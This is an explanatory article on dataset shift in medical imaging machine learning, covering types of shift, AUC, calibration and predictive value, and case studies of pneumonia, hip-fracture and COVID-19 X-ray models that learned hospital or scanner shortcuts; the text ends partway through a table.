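# Dataset shift failures in deployed medical imaging and other applied machine learning

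## What dataset shift is and how its effects are measured

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. In a hospital, it may come from a new scanner, an older group of patients, lower disease prevalence or a revised definition of the diagnosis. The model does not change, but its outputs are wrong more often, or the same output comes to mean something else. The term dates from 2009, when Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues published the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. They pointed out that textbook methods assume identical conditions in training and in use, but that the conditions differ in most practical applications. Their example was an email filter that takes years to build while the spam keeps changing.

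### Why a good test result may not travel

The medical models discussed here are mostly classifiers, programs that take an input such as an X-ray and return a score for how likely a condition is. To build one, developers collect images labelled as disease or no disease and split them into training, validation and test sets, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's scores on the training set with the labels and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the errors. Developers use the validation set during training to check that the model is not simply memorising its training images. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use the model's accuracy on it to estimate accuracy on new patients.

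A model's test-set performance is a sound estimate of its performance on new patients as long as they come from the same source. Developers usually split their images at random into training and test sets, so both sets are samples of one population, and another sample from it should give a similar result, apart from chance variation. This reasoning does not extend to a hospital with different scanners and patients. Medical statisticians therefore distinguish internal from external tests. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines an internal test as one that uses data from the population that supplied the training data, and an external test as one that uses patients from a different place, period or setting.

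Castro and colleagues note that reported accuracy becomes unrealistic when developers reuse the same test set over many rounds of improvement, because information from it slowly leaks into the model. After deployment, accuracy is hard or impossible to compute because the images arrive without confirmed diagnoses. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent failures" for cases where the software keeps producing predictions and gives no warning after the assumptions behind them have stopped holding.

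### Which part of the distribution changes

Write X for the input (the image) and Y for the outcome (disease or not). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case in which P(X,Y) differs between training and use. Probability theory offers two ways of splitting it into factors:

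P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

Here P(X) is how often each sort of image occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of disease given the image. P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X|Y) is how often each sort of image occurs among patients with the disease, or among those without it. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a hospital might train a model on younger patients and then use it on older ones, while any given set of findings carries the same risk as before. In principle, a correct model of P(Y|X) needs no change. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the 2009 book, gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits. However, a model that is too simple may fit well only where the training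 data were dense, and Castro and colleagues stress that there is no guarantee a model will work for kinds of patients entirely absent from the training data.

In **prevalence shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Suppose a model comes from a referral hospital where half the patients have the disease, and moves to a clinic where one in ten has it, though the disease looks the same on the images of both. Now even a perfect model goes wrong, because the probability of disease given an image depends on how common the disease was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

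new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease at the old site)

An image correctly scored at 50% at the referral hospital had odds of 1 to 1. At the clinic, the odds are 1 to 9, so the correct score is 10%. This adjustment is easy to calculate from the new prevalence, but the model cannot provide that prevalence by itself.

In **concept shift**, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, so the same input comes to mean a different outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When medicine moved from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3, signs of organ failure replaced signs of inflammation, so an identical patient record could count as sepsis under one standard but not the other. The same problem arises when hospitals grade the same images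 by different rules. Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical solution short of relabelling the data, which is tedious.

Which of these shifts can occur depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues place medical diagnosis in the second group, since disease causes symptoms. They confine prevalence shift to that group and covariate shift to the first. But the direction of causation can depend on how the label was produced. To determine it, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would be the same, but a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the image, might well change.

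### New machines and the trouble with names

**Acquisition shift** is a change in how the data are recorded. Castro and colleagues define it by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image captures imperfectly. The anatomy stays the same, but P(X|Z), the distribution of images for a given anatomy, changes. Their example is a brain-tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in a clinic with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

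The literature disagrees on how to classify shifts caused by imaging equipment. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts scanner differences as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues treat new imaging equipment as a change in P(X|Y). The second classification seems more accurate. If a new machine makes every image darker, a patch of a given brightness no longer indicates the same probability of disease, so the condition for covariate shift fails.

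Different types of shift need different remedies. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. The team there gives more weight to the training patients who most resemble its own, the usual correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors. The team needs to calibrate the measurements instead. Conversely, methods that correct for acquisition shift fail when the prevalence has changed, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

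Real shifts often combine several types. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Fourteen years later, Butler and colleagues wrote that such mixtures are more common than not in healthcare. A new hospital typically brings different patients, different machines and a different disease rate, so it is more useful to check a case for each type of shift than to assign it to just one.

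### Shortcuts, and how they differ from overfitting

How much a shift reduces a model's accuracy depends largely on what the model learned. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when the stars and moons were elsewhere, because it had learned their position and ignored their shape.

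At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on pictures from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules, however many pictures it contains. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns quirks of its particular training examples, so it does worse on held-out data from its own hospital and the routine test reveals the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut, however, passes that test and fails only when a shift breaks the link between the feature it uses and the label. For instance, some chest X-ray models could recognise which hospital an image came from, which helped as long as the hospitals stayed the same.

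More data does not reliably prevent shortcut learning, since Geirhos and colleagues observe that large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts of their own. A fall in accuracy at a new site does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a different scanner or disease rate can also reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on genuine signs of disease.

### The measures, on ten patients

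Suppose a model estimates the probability, as a percentage, that each of ten patients has a disease. The four patients with the disease score 85, 75, 45 and 25, and the six without it score 60, 40, 20, 20, 20 and 10. Doctors order a further test for everyone who scores 30 or above, a cut-off called the **decision threshold**.

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here four of six, or 67%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here three of five, or 60%. People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is positive in about 86% of men with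 the cancer. That figure is the test's sensitivity, and it does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has the cancer.

The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. It does not depend on the threshold. For example, four cases and six non-cases make 24 pairs. If the case has the higher score in 21 of them, the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

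**Calibration** is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of disease. The ten scores average 40% and four of the ten patients are ill, so the model is right on average. A stricter check is whether about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have the disease. That check requires far more than ten patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.

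### Ranking patients and deciding about them

Now let a change of equipment raise every score by 10 points.

| | Original scores | Every score 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Patients flagged at 30 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Specificity | 67% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 44% |
| Average score (40% are ill) | 40% | 50% |

The order of the patients is the same, so the AUC is the same, but the doctors now send nearly everybody for the further test. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026) gives a short proof. AUC is the probability that a case's score exceeds a non-case's, and a strictly increasing function h keeps every pair in order because h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b.

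Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

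Choosing between models in real use by AUC alone can favor the one that leads to overtreatment. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, both tested externally on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

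Recalibration, which adjusts the threshold or the probabilities using local data, can correct a uniform rise in a model's scores. It cannot fix an incorrect ranking of patients, so a real fall in AUC requires retraining, other inputs or another model. A rise that isn't uniform can change the ranking. If one of a hospital's two scanners adds 10 points to every score and the other adds none, healthy patients scanned on the first can score higher than sick patients scanned on the second, and the hospital's overall AUC may fall.

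### When only the prevalence changes

A pure prevalence shift leaves P(X|Y) alone. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on how the scores of cases and of non-cases are distributed, so all three stay fixed. Positive predictive value does not. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it from Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

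A drop in disease prevalence can make a model's positive results less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if 20% of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are not, so 69% of the 260 flagged patients are ill. If 1% have the disease, the same model flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so about 8% of the 108 flagged patients are ill.

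Practice is less simple than this example because where a disease is rarer, its cases are often milder, and sensitivity and specificity then change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that both varied by 30% in a simulation. It also explains that a test from specialist care will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when general practitioners use it for screening.

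*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs in clinical settings* describes a model whose F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. The F1 score is an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is closer to the lower of the two. The share of abnormal images was 48.4% in the training data and 27.9% at the hospital. By a rough calculation, that difference explains perhaps half of the fall. If sensitivity and positive predictive value had both been 0.83 at the higher prevalence, the lower prevalence alone would reduce the F1 score to about 0.74. Possible causes of the rest include different scanners, clinical information that the hospital's radiologists had and the model lacked, and rib and collarbone fractures, which made up only 0.46% of the training examples and accounted for many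 of the misses.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated the effect of changes in prevalence. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, from X-rays to endoscopy, and tested them on samples that differed from the development data only in class mix, with the most common class outnumbering the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration generally worsened as the mix moved away from the balanced one used in development, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Without recalibration, the F1 score on the new mix differed from its development value by as much as 0.46. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence, and no newly labelled images, reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 earlier studies using the same data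 mentioned recalibration.

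## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: a model that recognised the hospital

In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet, a neural network that reads chest X-rays, detected pneumonia as well as radiologists do. Their training and test images all came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the model and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had tested a deep-learning radiology model on images from hospitals outside its training data.

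### Three hospital systems, five comparisons

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems.

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

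Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network with about seven million adjustable weights. Starting from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, they trained one version further on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, with the images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for internal tests, and used the Indiana images only as an external test for pneumonia.

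| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 at Indiana | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 at Indiana | No |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana | Yes |

The version trained on both hospitals had by far the best internal result and the largest drop. Its internal AUC was 0.931 when patients from the two hospitals were mixed, but when Zech and colleagues split the test by hospital, it was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The versions trained on a single hospital had scored 0.802 and 0.750 at their own hospitals, so training on both had hardly changed how well the model detected pneumonia within either one.

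### Why the hospital alone scores about 0.86

In a mixed test set, most of the pairs that AUC compares have the case at one hospital and the non-case at the other. Take a rule that ignores the image entirely and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 1 and every NIH X-ray a score of 0. Let *a* be the share of all pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of all non-cases that come from the NIH. For a random pair:

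- With probability *ab*, the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- With probability *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*, both are from the same hospital. Their scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- Otherwise the case is from the NIH and the non-case from Mount Sinai, and the rule gets the order wrong.

Adding these up gives

AUC = *ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2

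Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 cases, so *a* is 0.915. The NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 non-cases, so *b* is 0.799. The average is 0.857. Zech and colleagues, who added this check after outside review, reported 0.861. Their figure covers only the test patients. Judging from their accuracy figures, about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images were positive, slightly more than in the full data, and that is enough to explain the difference.

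The same calculation explains the other 0.07. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and orders the patients within each hospital exactly as well as the pooled model did.

| Case from | Non-case from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by hospital, then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 50% (ties) | 80.5% |
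| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% (ties) | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **AUC** | | | **0.857** | **0.929** |

The result is almost exactly the reported 0.931. This calculation does not prove that the network ranked patients this way, but it means that the 0.931 is not evidence of better pneumonia detection than the 0.805 and 0.733 indicate. If all the cases come from one source and all the non-cases from another, as in some COVID-19 datasets, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the rule that ignores the image has a perfect AUC.

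A model can reasonably use the hospital as evidence, since an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be pneumonia where the disease is common. But doctors need to know which patients at their own hospital have pneumonia, not whether a patient in New York is more likely to have it than one in Maryland, so the within-hospital figures are the relevant ones. What the model has learned about the first two hospitals is useless or misleading at a third.

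The pooled model was also nominally the best of the three at Indiana, where it scored 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756, so training on both hospitals may well have helped there. But its internal result was a poor forecast of its performance at Indiana. With the threshold set so that the model caught 95% of cases, its specificity was 71% on the mixed test set but 23% at Indiana, where it would have flagged roughly three in four patients without pneumonia. Only 1.3% of the flagged patients would have had pneumonia. Even these figures are generous, because Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately on each test set, which a hospital without its own labelled cases could not do.

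### Changing only the prevalence

The three hospital systems differed in many ways, so comparing their original data cannot show that prevalence made it useful for the model to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every dataset 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed. The third column below applies the formula (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 to each dataset.

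| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help the model predict it, and the internal AUC was a good estimate of the external one. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the gap between it and the AUC at Indiana widened. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the hospitals, scanners and labelling methods stayed the same throughout.

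The evidence that the imbalance lowered the model's absolute performance at Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced versions scored below the balanced one there, as expected if the network had learned to recognise the hospital rather than signs of disease in the lungs. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring version and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

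### How an X-ray reveals where it was taken

Zech and colleagues trained a network to predict the hospital system instead of the disease, to test whether the hospital could be identified from the images. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

To identify the hospital, the network relied heavily on the small metal markers that technicians place near the patient to show left and right, which differ between hospitals. Cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and counted how many were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. The average was about 36 in a sample of 100 images. They suspect the network detected subtle differences in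 how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

X-rays from a single hospital also contained clues to where they were taken. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The team inspected the images by hand and found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine was again correlated with the disease.

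Zech's essay for a wider audience, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, includes heatmaps of the image regions that raised or lowered the model's scores. One NIH patient with pneumonia had a predicted risk of 5%, which was in the top 2.5% of that dataset. The visible signs were in the lower right lung, but that area lowered the score. The largest positive contributions came from the bottom edge of the image. On other images, the word "PORTABLE" raised the score. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word does predict disease. Zech and colleagues say that heatmaps are a rough tool, and a handful of examples cannot show how often the model behaved like this.

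### Weak points of the study

The two comparisons without a significant drop were both at Indiana, where the test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so they do not show that the models transferred well. The Mount Sinai model's AUC there was 0.756, with a confidence interval from 0.674 to 0.838. That interval includes both the 0.802 the model scored at Mount Sinai and the 0.717 it scored at the NIH, where the drop was significant.

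The sites also defined pneumonia somewhat differently. At Mount Sinai, a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports assigned the labels, and it counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from the definitions, although the patients differed too: most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, and all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Prevalence, acquisition and concept all shifted together, and the study cannot show how much of each natural drop was due to any one of them.

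This failure occurred in a simulated screening task on archived images, with a research model that no hospital had deployed and no doctor had used. The study shows that internal test results can be badly inflated. Reviews covering many external tests are needed to establish how often other models show a drop.

### Hospital signatures in newer models

Chest X-rays in large public collections still carry signatures of their source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier that could tell almost perfectly which of four collections an X-ray came from: Boston, Stanford, the NIH or Spain. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, so differences in the angle of view do not explain the result.

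They also trained seven types of network on each collection to recognise five conditions and normal X-rays, and tested every network on the other three collections. One network trained on the Boston images had an average AUC of 0.879 on new images from Boston but 0.501 on those from Stanford, which is no better than guessing. Another, trained on NIH images, fell only from 0.913 to 0.895 on the Spanish images. Individual figures need some caution because Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed, and results for a single pair of collections could vary widely. Networks trained on the Stanford images scored between 0.543 and 0.880 on the Spanish ones. But no type of network was reliably robust, so choosing a different type does not look like the remedy.

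A more direct remedy is to train the model to remove information that identifies the hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, tried this for pneumonia. They first trained a network to learn general features from NIH and Stanford images without disease labels, then fitted a simple pneumonia classifier to those features using NIH labels. A separate simple classifier identified the hospital from the same features with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they repeated the first stage with a penalty on features that reveal the hospital, that accuracy fell to 85.0%, still far above chance. Pneumonia detection on a third dataset did not reliably improve. Its AUC averaged 0.780 over three runs without the penalty and 0.724 with it, and varied much more between runs with the penalty.

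Bouaziz and Chebouba suggest that the hospital and the disease are correlated in the data, so removing information about the hospital can also remove some information about the disease. The first stage, learning from unlabelled images of both hospitals, did help, raising the AUC on the third dataset to 0.780 from the 0.674 achieved with a network trained only on everyday photographs. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), a study of models that learn from X-rays and written reports together, still describes transfer between institutions as difficult because of such shortcuts.

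### Chest drains: a shortcut that travels

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Some shortcuts can keep working, such as recognising a pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors insert the drain, a tube, to let the air out. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, and they are easy to see on an X-ray.

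In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a copy of CheXNet that Zech had made public. A radiologist reviewed its errors on NIH images and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value was 90% for cases with a drain and 60% for those without. At a threshold that gave 50% specificity, the model missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

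The diagnosis matters most for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several distinct groups and good average performance hides poor performance on one of them. The important shift here is from the archive, where most patients have been treated, to the emergency room, where they have not. Testing the model at a second hospital would not reveal this shift if many of the X-rays in that hospital's archive also showed drains.

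The 0.17 gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the model relied on drains, because small, untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that radiologists often miss them too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two datasets, the models' scores for pneumothorax were consistently higher when a drain was present, even among patients who had no pneumothorax. This would not be expected if the models used only the appearance of the lung.

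Good training can avoid the problem, or at least keep it small. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model on several subgroups, including one defined by drains. The model's AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall, and no subgroup's AUC was lower by more than 0.05, the margin the study had set as clinically significant.

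### Hip fractures: scanner, department and patient

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts inside a single health system. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with 19 facts about the patient and the visit. These included age, weight, a recent fall, the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent. Models could predict every one of these from the image better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for urgency.

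Their fracture model, which used only the image, had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only data on how the hospital handled the visit, such as the scanner and the department, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues tested the same model on a different test set to find out how much of the 0.78 came from the fracture itself. They paired each fracture image with a non-fracture image from as similar a patient and visit as they could find. In such a set, the scanner and the patient's age are only weakly related to whether the patient has a fracture, so a model that depends on them performs worse.

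| How the non-fracture images were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex, the most obvious precaution, revealed almost nothing. Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint also reports that sensitivity stayed at about 75%, while specificity fell from 77% with random selection to 37% with full matching.

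Such a model could mislead a doctor even if its AUC holds up. A doctor who already knows that the patient is old and has just fallen will take the model's score as additional evidence, with no way of noticing that it may partly reflect the same age and fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score and the patient facts as if they were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86, so the loss from counting evidence twice was small.

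However, this was a weak model, trained on only 572 fractures with a simple method chosen so that the team could train and compare many models quickly. The team repeated the matching test on a much stronger hip-fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images, four times the fracture rate and more carefully checked labels. They also used a separate network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, which removed the edges where markers and text appear, and they kept the cropped image at a much higher resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in the Adelaide data, so the test there was less severe, and the two projects differed in too many ways to say which difference explains why matching did not lower the Adelaide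 model's AUC.

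## COVID-19 on chest X-rays: when the source of an image gives away the diagnosis

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the diagnosis, because both training hospitals had patients with and without the disease. In many early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an image completely determined its label. Few hospitals had released X-rays of the new disease, so researchers took positive images from new public collections of images uploaded by doctors or cut out of journal articles, and negative images from large archives that predated the pandemic. A network could then label the images correctly by recognising which collection they came from, without learning anything about COVID-19.

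### One collection for the sick, another for the well

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several such studies. In one, Narin and colleagues compared 50 COVID-19 images from the most popular public collection with 50 healthy X-rays from another dataset, and reported 98% accuracy. The second dataset contained only children's X-rays, so a network could have scored well just by telling children from adults.

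Confounding means that a third factor, here the source of the image, is linked to both the image's appearance and its label. Researchers at the University of Washington call it "worst-case confounding" when every positive image in a dataset comes from one source and every negative image from another. Some techniques weaken a model's dependence on the source, but according to the university's Allen School of computer science, they do not work when the source and the label are perfectly linked. They require some patients who break the pattern, such as healthy people X-rayed at the COVID-19 hospital, and these datasets had none.

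The published results were also implausibly good. Many infected people have no visible changes in the lungs, and any changes that do appear resemble those of other diseases. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* reported an AUC of 0.67 for radiologists judging from X-rays alone and 0.68 for an algorithm. Papers on other models had reported AUCs of 0.95 and above.

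Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify the source of a chest X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They resized X-rays from four collections so that the shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to identify the collection from what was left. The AUC for distinguishing between each pair of collections was between 0.928 and 0.999.

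Maguolo and Nanni then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the negatives of two archives, and tested it with negatives from a third. The lungs were still hidden, so a fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5. It was 0.68 with new negatives from the NIH, 0.62 with those from Stanford, and at most 0.42 with those from the children's dataset. The network labelled nearly everything as COVID-19. They suggest that it had learned to recognise the two negative archives and treated any other image as positive, because the COVID-19 collection, with images from all over the world, had no distinctive look. The children's X-rays resembled the two archives even less than the COVID-19 images did, which would explain an AUC below 0.5.

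### The audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee

The best-known study of the problem is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021). Research teams had mostly published directions for building their models, not the trained models themselves, and the same directions can produce somewhat different models because training involves chance. So the Washington team designed one model representative of dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and eventually audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

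The researchers trained the models on a dataset assembled like those in the published articles, then tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The models did very well on the first test, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on the second.

To find out whether shortcuts were responsible, the team looked for the features behind the scores in three ways. They first made saliency maps, the kind of heatmap Zech had made for the pneumonia model. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

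The team next used generative adversarial networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. In this method, one network alters images while a second learns to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushes the first to make its changes convincing. The original models typically assigned the altered images to the opposite class. DeGrave told Physics World that the models must therefore have relied on the features that had changed.

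Finally, the team took pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and swapped the text between them by hand. This confirmed that the models' performance depended partly on the text.

The models also relied on the patient's position, which, like the word "PORTABLE" in the pneumonia study, can indicate how ill the patient is. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains that staff usually X-ray the sickest patients lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, and healthier patients standing, with the beam passing from back to front.

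Changing the network's architecture made little difference to any of this, while changing the data made a large one.

### When both classes come from similar sources

Taking positive and negative images from the same place may not be enough to make a model work elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues tried a version of this by training models on their second dataset, which came from a single region and so seemed less prone to confounding, but those models also did much worse on external data.

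In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison. They trained a network on a mixture of six collections, three of COVID-19 and three of other pneumonia, and got an AUC of 0.997, which they found suspiciously high. They then trained it on one source per class and tested it on sources it had not seen. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared COVIDx, a popular dataset merged from several public ones, with data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit.

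| Study | Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
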